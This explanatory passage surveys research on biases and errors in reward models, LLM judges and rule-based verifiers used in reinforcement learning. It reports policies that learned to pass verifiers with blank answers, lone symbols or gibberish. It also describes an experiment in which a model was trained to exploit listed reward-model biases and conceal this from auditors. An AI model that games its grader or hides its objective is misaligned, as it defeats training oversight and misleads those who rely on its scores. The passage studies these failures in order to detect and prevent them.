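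They also planted biases to test whether the search would find them. They made two copies of an ordinary reward model's scores. In one copy they raised the score of every answer with a chosen feature, and in the other, which served as the judge's scores, they lowered it. The features were an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. The proposal step often identified the right feature even when the random noise was much larger than the planted signal. It did best when the feature appeared in some of the sampled answers but not in nearly all of them.

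Success with so little signal is only limited reassurance, because the language model may propose obvious features such as lists and headings whatever the scores are. The test also covered only the first proposals, with ten trials per condition, and all three features were known from earlier research. How often the full search would find an unfamiliar bias is unknown.

### False discoveries

With thousands of candidates, some will look like biases by chance. Testing on fresh prompts and correcting for multiple tests remove most of that risk, but they don't correct for the side effects of editing. The search uses GPT-5 mini for every edit, so it favors features that appear to have large effects when GPT-5 mini adds them. In the final test, GPT-5 mini's edits produced the largest effect for 12 of the 17 features, when about six would be expected by chance. The long TikTok bullets are an extreme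 case, with an effect of +6.37 when GPT-5 mini made the edits and +0.27 when Claude Haiku did.

The test is also looser than it sounds, because the two editing models that meet the condition on the reward model need not be the two that meet the condition on the judge. For the mistakes that lead to getting caught, the judge slightly preferred Claude Haiku's edits, and Grok's edits hardly changed the score. Only GPT-5 mini's edits clearly met both conditions. The same is true of one other feature that passed, advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory.

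Each comparison also uses an original answer and a single rewrite, the design that produced misleading results in RATE's film-review experiment. Agreement among three editing models helps only if their side effects differ. Rewriting doesn't always raise scores, since adding emojis lowered them by 2.20 points on the broad set of prompts. But some of the original answers were curt refusals. In all three of the paper's randomly chosen examples for the "getting caught" feature, the original was a refusal, one of them just "I can't help with this." Almost any added sentence might raise the score of such an answer. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would test this. The objection applies less to triple spaces, because they add no content.

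Plausible explanations of a reward model's choices often fail when tested. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models explain why one answer outscored another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the reward model's own responses reached 38% to 48%.

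A weak filter can therefore let through many false positives. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for unlisted biases in judges rather than reward models. They started from seven known biases and added these to wrong or inferior answers. When a judge preferred one of these answers, they asked it to explain its verdict, and a larger model read the explanation and named any new bias it suggested. They then tested each new bias on questions with objectively correct answers, to avoid relying on another judge's preferences. However, they accepted any bias that raised the judge's error rate, however slightly, and an edit with no real effect would do that about half the time.

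Lai and colleagues report between 14 and 48 biases per judge and conclude that stronger models have fewer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the count fell from 48 for the smallest model to 27 and then 19 for the largest. But the average rise in error rate from the accepted biases grew from 4.5 to 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The smallest model was wrong 48.6% of the time before any edit, which is close to guessing, so some of its 48 biases are probably noise.

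### Scoring every one-word answer

A search that relies on a language model's proposals can miss biases that the model doesn't propose. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten reward models score every token (word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

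The highest scores mostly went to words such as "love" and "freedom", but the lowest-scoring words differed widely between models. One Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, along with "homosexuals".

The researchers also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. The ranking for "worst" was not simply the reverse of the ranking for "best", and some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions. On positive questions, most of the models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. The pattern reversed on the negative question, though clearly in only five of the ten models. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters which answer is better, instead of which is worse, may leave reward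 models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. This is speculative, because they changed the question put to the reward models, not the one put to raters.

The models also tended to give common words higher scores. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant preference for common words.

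| Question | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Most of the apparent preference on the "best" question therefore disappears. The result for "worst" is harder to explain away.

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had about 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items. The item "Black people" ranked around 203rd among visitors but 6,591st on average among the reward models. They suspect that training data meant to prevent harmful answers contains many rejected answers that mention minority groups, and that reward models therefore learn to penalize the mention itself.

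One result supports this explanation. In a search for answers of two or three tokens, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. A reward model that had learned hostility toward the group should have scored the word higher as an answer to "worst". A general penalty for mentioning the group could still do harm, because a policy trained on it might avoid legitimate discussion. The human ranking is a rough standard because the website's visitors aren't a representative sample, they see pictures, and they compare two items instead of judging an answer to a question.

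The scan is exhaustive only for single-token answers to a few questions. For longer answers, an algorithm repeatedly swapped tokens to raise or lower the score. The highest-scoring answers it found were often ungrammatical strings with emojis, which a policy might never write.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, and the scan suggested that this base model influences the reward model's scores. Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preferences, but the one built on Gemma scored "love" highest and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this pattern with 54 versions of the question, using a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and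 communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Among the same ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher on positive questions, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

The ten models differ in other ways too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data with identical settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, around 100,000 pairs largely closed the gap, but the same amount did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two. Before any reward training, the Llama and Gemma language models show the same difference in the probabilities they give these words.

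Kumar and colleagues found the opposite for identity prefixes. Models that started with different preferences became much more alike after training on the same data. This may be because preference data often contains personal statements but seldom bears on whether love is greater than freedom. The base model's tendencies may remain where the data gives little guidance.

There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is, so calling this difference a bias requires some other standard. The concern is that the preference comes from the base model and not from the raters whose values the reward model should represent. A shared base model also makes two reward models weaker checks on each other than their separate training might suggest.

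### Looking for a grader's biases in the trained policy

A policy learns what its grader rewards, so one could look for unlisted biases by training a policy and checking it for odd habits. To study such habits, Marks and colleagues, in an experiment at Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit a list of reward model biases and conceal that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

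The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as favoring answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited more of these biases, but left five of them out of this training. The model began to exploit those five more often too. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Automated questioning often got the model to admit it before this last stage, but almost never afterward, even when the questioner already knew what the model was doing.

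A policy's habits therefore don't reliably show what its grader rewards. The replication's training used no real reward model, since the "reward" was a classifier's count of the listed biases. The policy acquired the five omitted habits by reading about them, so an investigator who assumed that training had rewarded every odd habit would have been wrong about those five. Asking the policy didn't help either, although the habits remained visible in its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature of the model's internal activations that was active where the model exploited a bias, but they don't know whether the feature would have led an investigator to the hidden objective.

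Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn a bias that their search finds, because ordinary answers are too unlike the text that triggers it. For example, if a reward model favors triple spaces, a policy that never writes them can't be rewarded for them.

### What an empty search proves

Thirteen of the 20 topics produced no bias that reached the final test. How reassuring this is depends on how often the search finds a bias that exists. Suppose half of all topics have a serious bias and the search detects it 60% of the time, with no false finds. After an empty search, the chance that the topic has one is

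(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.29

The search's real detection rate is unknown and probably varies with the kind of bias. The planted-bias test is some evidence that the search would notice an obvious formatting preference. It is much weaker evidence that the search would notice a preference for a feature missing from the sampled answers, like the triple spaces, which the search came across only because of a typo.

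The search can't find some biases, however long it runs. Its instructions discourage features that would take major changes to add, which rules out many possible problems with an answer's length or reasoning. It also can't find a preference that the judge shares. Adding "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points with all three editing models, but the judge's average preference for it was exactly 50%, so the feature didn't count as a bias. A policy trained on those scores could still learn to end every answer that way. Using several judges from different developers, or having people judge a sample of the candidates, would reduce this problem.

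*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) instead offers a formal guarantee that limits the harm a judge's bias can do. The guarantee covers any measurable bias, so it gives little protection against a bias that changes scores only in circumstances nobody has tested.

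## Stress tests of verifiers that return pass or fail

When a verifier returns only pass or fail, its bias appears as wrong verdicts that cluster on a recognizable kind of answer, not as a slightly higher score for a confident tone. For example, it might reject most correct answers written in degrees, or accept most blank ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such faults.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
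|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Verifier B | 500 | 0 | 100 | 400 |

Both verifiers are 90% accurate. Verifier A has a false negative rate of 100/500 = 20% and no false positives, while Verifier B has a false positive rate of 20% and no false negatives. J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is 0.8 for both, so neither accuracy nor J distinguishes them.

Many papers report recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, or one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is 83% for Verifier B (500/600). Precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were right, Verifier B would accept those 50 and 20% of the 950 wrong ones, and its precision would fall to 21%. A verifier with high precision on a strong model's answers may therefore have much lower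 precision early in training, when most answers are wrong.

If the 100 wrong answers that Verifier B accepts have nothing in common, a policy can learn little from them. But if they are all blank, the false positive rate is 100% for blank answers and zero for the rest, and a policy can pass every question by writing nothing. A stress test checks for such clusters by giving the verifier many answers of each kind and reporting the error rate for each kind.

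### Right answers in unexpected notation

A rule-based verifier compares answers with the key by fixed rules, so it can recognize only the equivalences its programmers anticipated. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of correct answers that the rule-based verifier rejected. In one, the key lists an angle as π/4 and the model gives 45°. In the other, the key has the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model writes out the formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

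To measure how often this happens, they collected answers to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the key. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts and nearly always agreed with them. The researchers also tested a set of general science questions. The table shows the false negative rates of three widely used verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

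| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly compares strings) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math (parses formulas) | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face (parses formulas) | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The paper's headline figure is that rule-based verifiers reject 14% of correct answers, but on the mathematics sets this matches only the simplest of the three. The other two reject 7% to 8% on average. For all three, at least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

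Even when a verifier has a low false negative rate, many of the answers it rejects can be correct. On the four mathematics sets, 7% to 24% of the answers the Hugging Face verifier rejected were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

False negatives became more common with stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and more likely to have several correct forms. If so, a verifier that works well at the start of training may reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

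The settings of a verifier matter as much as the choice of program. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewrites, all mathematically identical to the key. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of the rewrites. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, probably because it allowed a small percentage error. A sample of ordinary answers would be unlikely to expose this false positive.

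### Giving rejected answers a second check

A hybrid verifier applies the rules first and asks a language model to check only the answers that the rules reject. An answer passes if either check accepts it, so the hybrid rejects fewer right answers than the rules alone but can accept more wrong ones. On DeepScaleR, the Hugging Face rules rejected 6.5% of right answers. Huang and colleagues found that adding a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cut this to 3.2% but raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 0.5% to 1.4%.

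This trade-off improved the training results. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepScaleR with the rules alone averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with the hybrid raised the average to 57.3% but took about a quarter longer.

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the hybrid by fine-tuning the small model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's. On the answers the rules had rejected, the small model's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But the policy trained with this better verifier scored only 55.6%.

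GPT-4o regraded the answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint as an outside check on the fine-tuned verifier. The rewards from the two graders stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the fine-tuned verifier's reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, and the verifier often accepted either one. The same thing happened on two other training sets.

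| Training set | Rules only | Hybrid with the fine-tuned model | Hybrid with another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 55.0% | 55.6% | 57.3% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7% | 55.5% | 60.6% |
| General science | 41.4% | 35.9% | 45.0% |

The first two rows give average scores on the mathematics benchmarks at the best checkpoint, so they leave out the later collapse. The last row gives scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the policy had scored 36.4% before training. On DeepScaleR, the other model is the untrained one. On the other two sets, it is General-Verifier, which another team had fine-tuned for verification.

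### Do probes predict which verifier a policy will exploit?

After finding the two tricks, Huang and colleagues built a battery of 13 kinds of bogus answer and used it to test verifiers on 471 DeepScaleR problems. For four of these kinds, the table shows the share of bogus answers each verifier accepted. It also shows whether a policy exploited the verifier when it was part of a hybrid.

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Opening that vouches for the answer | Instructions to the verifier | Exploited in training |
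|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B, untrained | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 5.3% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | 16.1% | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | 3.6% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | Not tried |

The probe results only partly match the training results. The fine-tuned model accepted gibberish half as often as the untrained model, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks that worked against it. No policy exploited the untrained model, even though it accepted more than a fifth of the empty and gibberish answers.

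Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find the untrained model's flaws. That is hard to reconcile with the other run, in which a policy that started from the same Qwen model found single symbols and gibberish on its own. Chance may have played a part, because a policy has to produce a trick by accident before training can reinforce it. The prompts also differed. During training, the fine-tuned model was given the question along with the two answers, while the untrained one was given only the answers. But General-Verifier was also given the question, and it was not exploited.

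The results for xVerify-3B are more consistent. It accepted almost none of the bogus answers, and during training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues recommend this type of verifier because there is no written reasoning for a bogus answer to influence, but they tested only two, both from the same family. Qwen2.5-72B writes out its reasoning and still accepted at most 1.3% of the answers in each of these four classes, so written reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

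### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the same weakness by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. A training run collapsed when the policy began writing answers of fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed these answers even though its prompt included the correct one. The team then tested ten strings that also contained no solution on five sets of questions, two of general reasoning and three of mathematics. Four strings were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, three were English phrases that open a piece of reasoning, and three were the word "solution" in other languages. The false positive rates below are averages over the five sets, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

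| Judge | Blank or punctuation | English opening phrase | "Solution" in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85.9% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3% | 79.9% | 58.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.1% | 17.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 27.9% | 8.1% |
| o1 | 3.8% | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| General-Verifier | 12.5% | 15.7% | 0.1% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. Even for newer models, though, ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. On VerifyBench, a human-checked test of verifiers, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time and GPT-4o 94.2%. A benchmark made of real attempts at a problem contains few blank answers, so a verifier can accept most blanks and still score well.

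Even averages over a class of strings can hide large differences within it. A blank space fooled General-Verifier 45% of the time, while the three punctuation marks fooled it less than 2% of the time on average. One of the English phrases also fooled it 45% of the time, and the other two about 1%. A battery with only one or two contentless strings could easily have missed both weaknesses.

Results also varied by question set. Claude 4 accepted a blank answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems but to none of the questions in the multi-subject set.

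The two papers report very different results for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 63% of blank or punctuation answers in one and 0.4% of empty symbols in the other. The most likely reason is that the prompts differed. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the two answers to compare, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate over all ten strings fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. When the prompt includes the question, the judge may check whether the reference answer solves the problem instead of whether the policy's answer matches it. Removing the question helped much less on NaturalReasoning, a general dataset, where the rate fell from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question can also make an equivalent answer harder to recognize. If the reference answer is "3 hours" and the policy writes "180", the judge needs the question to know that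 the answer should be in minutes.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger models didn't reliably have lower rates either. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had the lowest rate in its family, but its verdicts agreed with people's hardly more often than chance. A verifier that rejected everything would have no false positives, so the false positive rate means little without the false negative rate.

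#### Retraining on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues repaired a verifier by adding examples of answers with no content to its training data. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had released. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a full solution, kept only the first sentence, which usually just restates the task, and labeled that sentence as an incorrect answer. None of the ten test strings appeared in this data.

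| Model (7 billion parameters) | Average false positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, only prompted | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned with the truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Training on the truncated answers removed most of the remaining false positives without making the verifier noticeably worse at ordinary grading. But most of the improvement over the prompted model came from the original data, which contained no examples aimed at this weakness. Fine-tuning therefore made this verifier more robust, while it made Huang and colleagues' verifier easier to fool with most of the bogus answers. The two teams used different base models, data and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show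 which of these differences mattered.

The repaired verifier has not been tested in a training run, where a policy could find new strings that it wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges hardened against one set of misleading tokens still accepted 8.75% to 31% of answers containing newly discovered ones.

### Programs with planted bugs

Verifiers that are ordinary programs can be tested like other software. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses fuzzing, which is feeding a program many odd inputs to see where it fails. He wrote a deliberately buggy verifier and a stricter one for each of three tasks: checking a final number, checking a tool call (a structured instruction from a model to another program) and checking short Python functions. A script then altered answers in known ways, such as by naming the right number before giving a different final answer,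 and both verifiers graded every case.

Each case has a known correct verdict, so the test measures false positive and false negative rates. It also measures an exploit-candidate rate, the share of all cases that the buggy verifier accepts and the strict one rejects. Calculating this rate doesn't require labels, so developers can use the same comparison to find suspicious answers in a large unlabeled collection.

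| Task | Wrong answers per run | False positive rate, buggy verifier | Exploit-candidate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final number | 120 of 200 | 83.2% | 49.8% |
| Tool call | 500 of 500 | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Python function | 100 of 100 | 55.7% | 55.7% |

The strict verifiers accepted none of the wrong answers. These rates don't estimate how often real verifiers fail, because Ray chose both the bugs and the alterations that trigger them. The tool-call and Python sets also contain no right answers, so a strict verifier that rejected everything would have scored just as well on them.

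The experiment is more useful for showing which checks remove which mistakes. For tool calls, the buggy verifier checked only that the required fields were present. Checking the tool's name lowered the false positive rate from 87.4% to 74.8%, and checking the values in the fields lowered it to 37.4%. Rejecting extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text removed the remaining false positives. For the Python functions, the buggy verifier accepted a program that just printed the expected output. Requiring the function to return the right value lowered the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding tests that the program's author couldn't see lowered it to zero. How much each check appears to help depends on the order in which the checks are added. On the final-number task, a check for contradictory answers removed no false positives, possibly because an earlier rule requiring a marked final answer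 had already caught those cases.

Ray also ran some of the cases through existing open-source programs. The Hugging Face verifier from the earlier tests accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the correct value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer, and a lenient teacher might accept them too. jsonschema, a program that checks structured data, accepted none of the 80 faulty tool calls, but it had failed to read any of them, so the test didn't show whether it can catch a faulty call that it can read. A battery should therefore count unreadable answers separately from rejected ones.

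### Tests that reject working code

Unit tests are often the verifier for programming tasks, and two audits by OpenAI show how they go wrong. Both audits concern benchmarks, where a faulty test distorts a published score. Unit tests also serve as rewards in training, where a faulty test would withhold reward from working code.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repair tasks from open-source projects. A model's repair passes if it satisfies the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* examined 138 tasks that models often failed and reported material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for behavior the task didn't specify.

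One test that is too narrow imports a helper function by name, so any repair that doesn't define a function with that name fails immediately. OpenAI's example of a test that is too wide comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original developers had fixed three problems in one function and tested all three, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but still failed.

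The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose to audit, which had many failures. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. This selection also favors false negatives, since an auditor who studies failed repairs will mostly find correct ones that the tests rejected. Finding false positives requires looking at wrong repairs that passed. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that did this. For 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed. The benchmark therefore produces both false negatives and false positives.

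OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, released a revised version in September 2026 instead of retiring the benchmark.

More tests don't always help. In the audit with the attacker, language models wrote extra tests to close the loopholes, but 61.9% of the time these tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

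### One wrong number in a finished document

Computer-use agents, which operate software through its ordinary screens, produce work that is harder to check than a number or a function. A task may end in a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI tested verifiers for office tasks of this kind. The company had coding models write 603 verifiers, and every one gave full marks to the reference solution. For 38 of the tasks, its researchers changed the most important number in the finished work. None of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 deducted only 0.4% to 10.7% of the score for the error.

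These verifiers add up partial credit, which explains the small penalties. If a verifier checks 20 equally weighted items and the headline figure is one of them, a report that gets only that figure wrong still earns 95%. Shi and colleagues recommend making such facts a hard requirement, so that a report with the wrong headline figure fails the whole task.

All-or-nothing checks can reject acceptable work if they cover details that don't matter. In one task from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, an agent that schedules the right meeting with a small difference in timing or format gets zero, the same score as an agent that does nothing.

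Replacing the program with a judge introduced other errors. One judge read only the text extracted from a financial memo. It scored a reference solution known to be perfect at 0.5, but gave credit for charts it couldn't see. Adding a model that could read images raised the score to 0.98. Another judge gave three copies of the same work scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

Scale AI sells training data and graders, and the post gives few details of its methods. The reported 99.5% agreement between programs and judge covers only items the judge had passed, so it leaves out right answers that the judge rejected. The corruption test is more convincing because its result is unflattering and anyone with a verifier and a reference solution can repeat the test.

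### What a verifier battery should contain

A verifier should give the same verdict when only the form of an answer changes, and a different verdict when a right answer becomes wrong. A battery should test both kinds of change, because a verifier that always gives the same verdict can pass either test alone.

| Kind of answer | How to make it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent correct forms | Rewrite a right answer in other notation, units or wording | Pass |
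| Near misses | Change one digit, sign or unit, or add a different final answer after the right one | Fail |
| Contentless answers | Submit blanks, lone symbols, opening phrases or gibberish | Fail |
| Format changes | Add or remove spaces, markup or a final-answer marker, on both right and wrong answers | Same as before the change |

For code, the equivalent forms are programs that solve the task in different ways, and the near misses are programs that fail only on unusual inputs. For office work, the near misses are finished documents with one important value changed.

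Labelling test answers as correct or incorrect takes as much care as writing them. An answer with a changed digit may still fall within the rounding that a question allows, and two formulas that look equivalent may differ for some inputs. Computer algebra can confirm many mathematical rewrites. The task description must state the rule for other cases, such as whether an unmarked answer counts, before anyone can call the verifier's verdict a mistake.

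Each kind should include many different examples. Results should appear separately for each kind and each question set, with the number of cases, because zero failures in 100 tries is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. The test should also use the exact prompt, settings and answer-extraction code planned for training, since the prompt alone made so much difference to Qwen2.5-72B.

A fixed set of answers also becomes less representative of the policy's answers as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. If those answers include a new trick, such as the single symbols that Huang and colleagues found, testers can add it to the battery for the next verifier.

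## Training experiments with flawed graders

A stress test counts a verifier's mistakes on a fixed set of answers. The count doesn't reliably predict how much those mistakes will harm training, because a policy may learn to trigger one mistake constantly and never come across another. Researchers measure this harm by training policies against graders with known flaws and then scoring the policies with a better grader. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 46 studies that trained a policy and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a policy can reproduce may halt or reverse it.

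### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B to write short Python functions. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests passed. During training, the researchers inverted some of the pass/fail results. In the main experiment, each inversion applied to every answer in a GRPO group. The researchers then scored the trained policies on 90 other problems, using the correct results.

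In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the average score late in training was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one point of that when they inverted up to 20% of groups, fell by about two points at 30%, and fell much further at 40% and above. Gupta and Joshi cite this work as showing tolerance to noise of up to 15%, but Plesner and colleagues claim no safe threshold. At 20% noise, their 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

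The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, an answer with advantage A receives on average

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

In the earlier example of eight answers with two right, inverting 20% of groups shrinks the average advantages from +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.04 and −0.35. The policy still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. At 50%, the averages are zero.

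Some of the measured improvement may come from better formatting, because the researchers deducted 0.25 for any answer without a code block and never inverted that penalty.

Noise that strikes individual answers did more harm. The table shows the best score in each run when 10% of results were wrong.

| Results inverted together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
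| All tests for all answers in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all answers in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Groups with only wrong answers probably account for part of the gap. Inverting the whole group changes every reward from 0 to 1, but the rewards are still equal, so they provide no training signal. If each answer's reward is inverted independently, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one of eight wrong answers earns a reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65, more than a right answer received in the example above.

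Real mistakes probably fall between these two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question were correlated at 0.53, although some questions may simply be harder to grade.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) inverted the rewards for a fixed share of mathematics questions, according to Gupta and Joshi. With rewards inverted on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no rewards inverted. At 50% it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning (1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4).

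Results with Qwen models may overstate how much noise training can tolerate. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer test. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. If a model improves under random rewards, its improvement under noisy ones is weak evidence that the noise did no harm. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

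Slower learning can also become a permanent loss. When one team combined independent errors with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the original policy, its models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The team had also turned off clipping, which limits the size of each update. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Correcting for known error rates

The correction introduced earlier subtracts the false positive rate ρ⁺ from the reward and divides the result by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO would cancel this correction, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. They therefore use the corrected reward in place of the advantage.

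Their second method, called forward correction, needs only the false negative rate, ρ⁻. It gives each answer's update a weight:

w = ρ⁻ if the verifier accepts the answer

w = ρ⁻ − 1 if the verifier rejects it

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7. On average, training lowers the probability of wrong answers, which raises the probability of right ones because the probabilities must add up to 1. The gap between the two averages is J, so the update points in the same direction as it would with an accurate verifier. The method also avoids dividing by J, which would magnify random variation when J is small.

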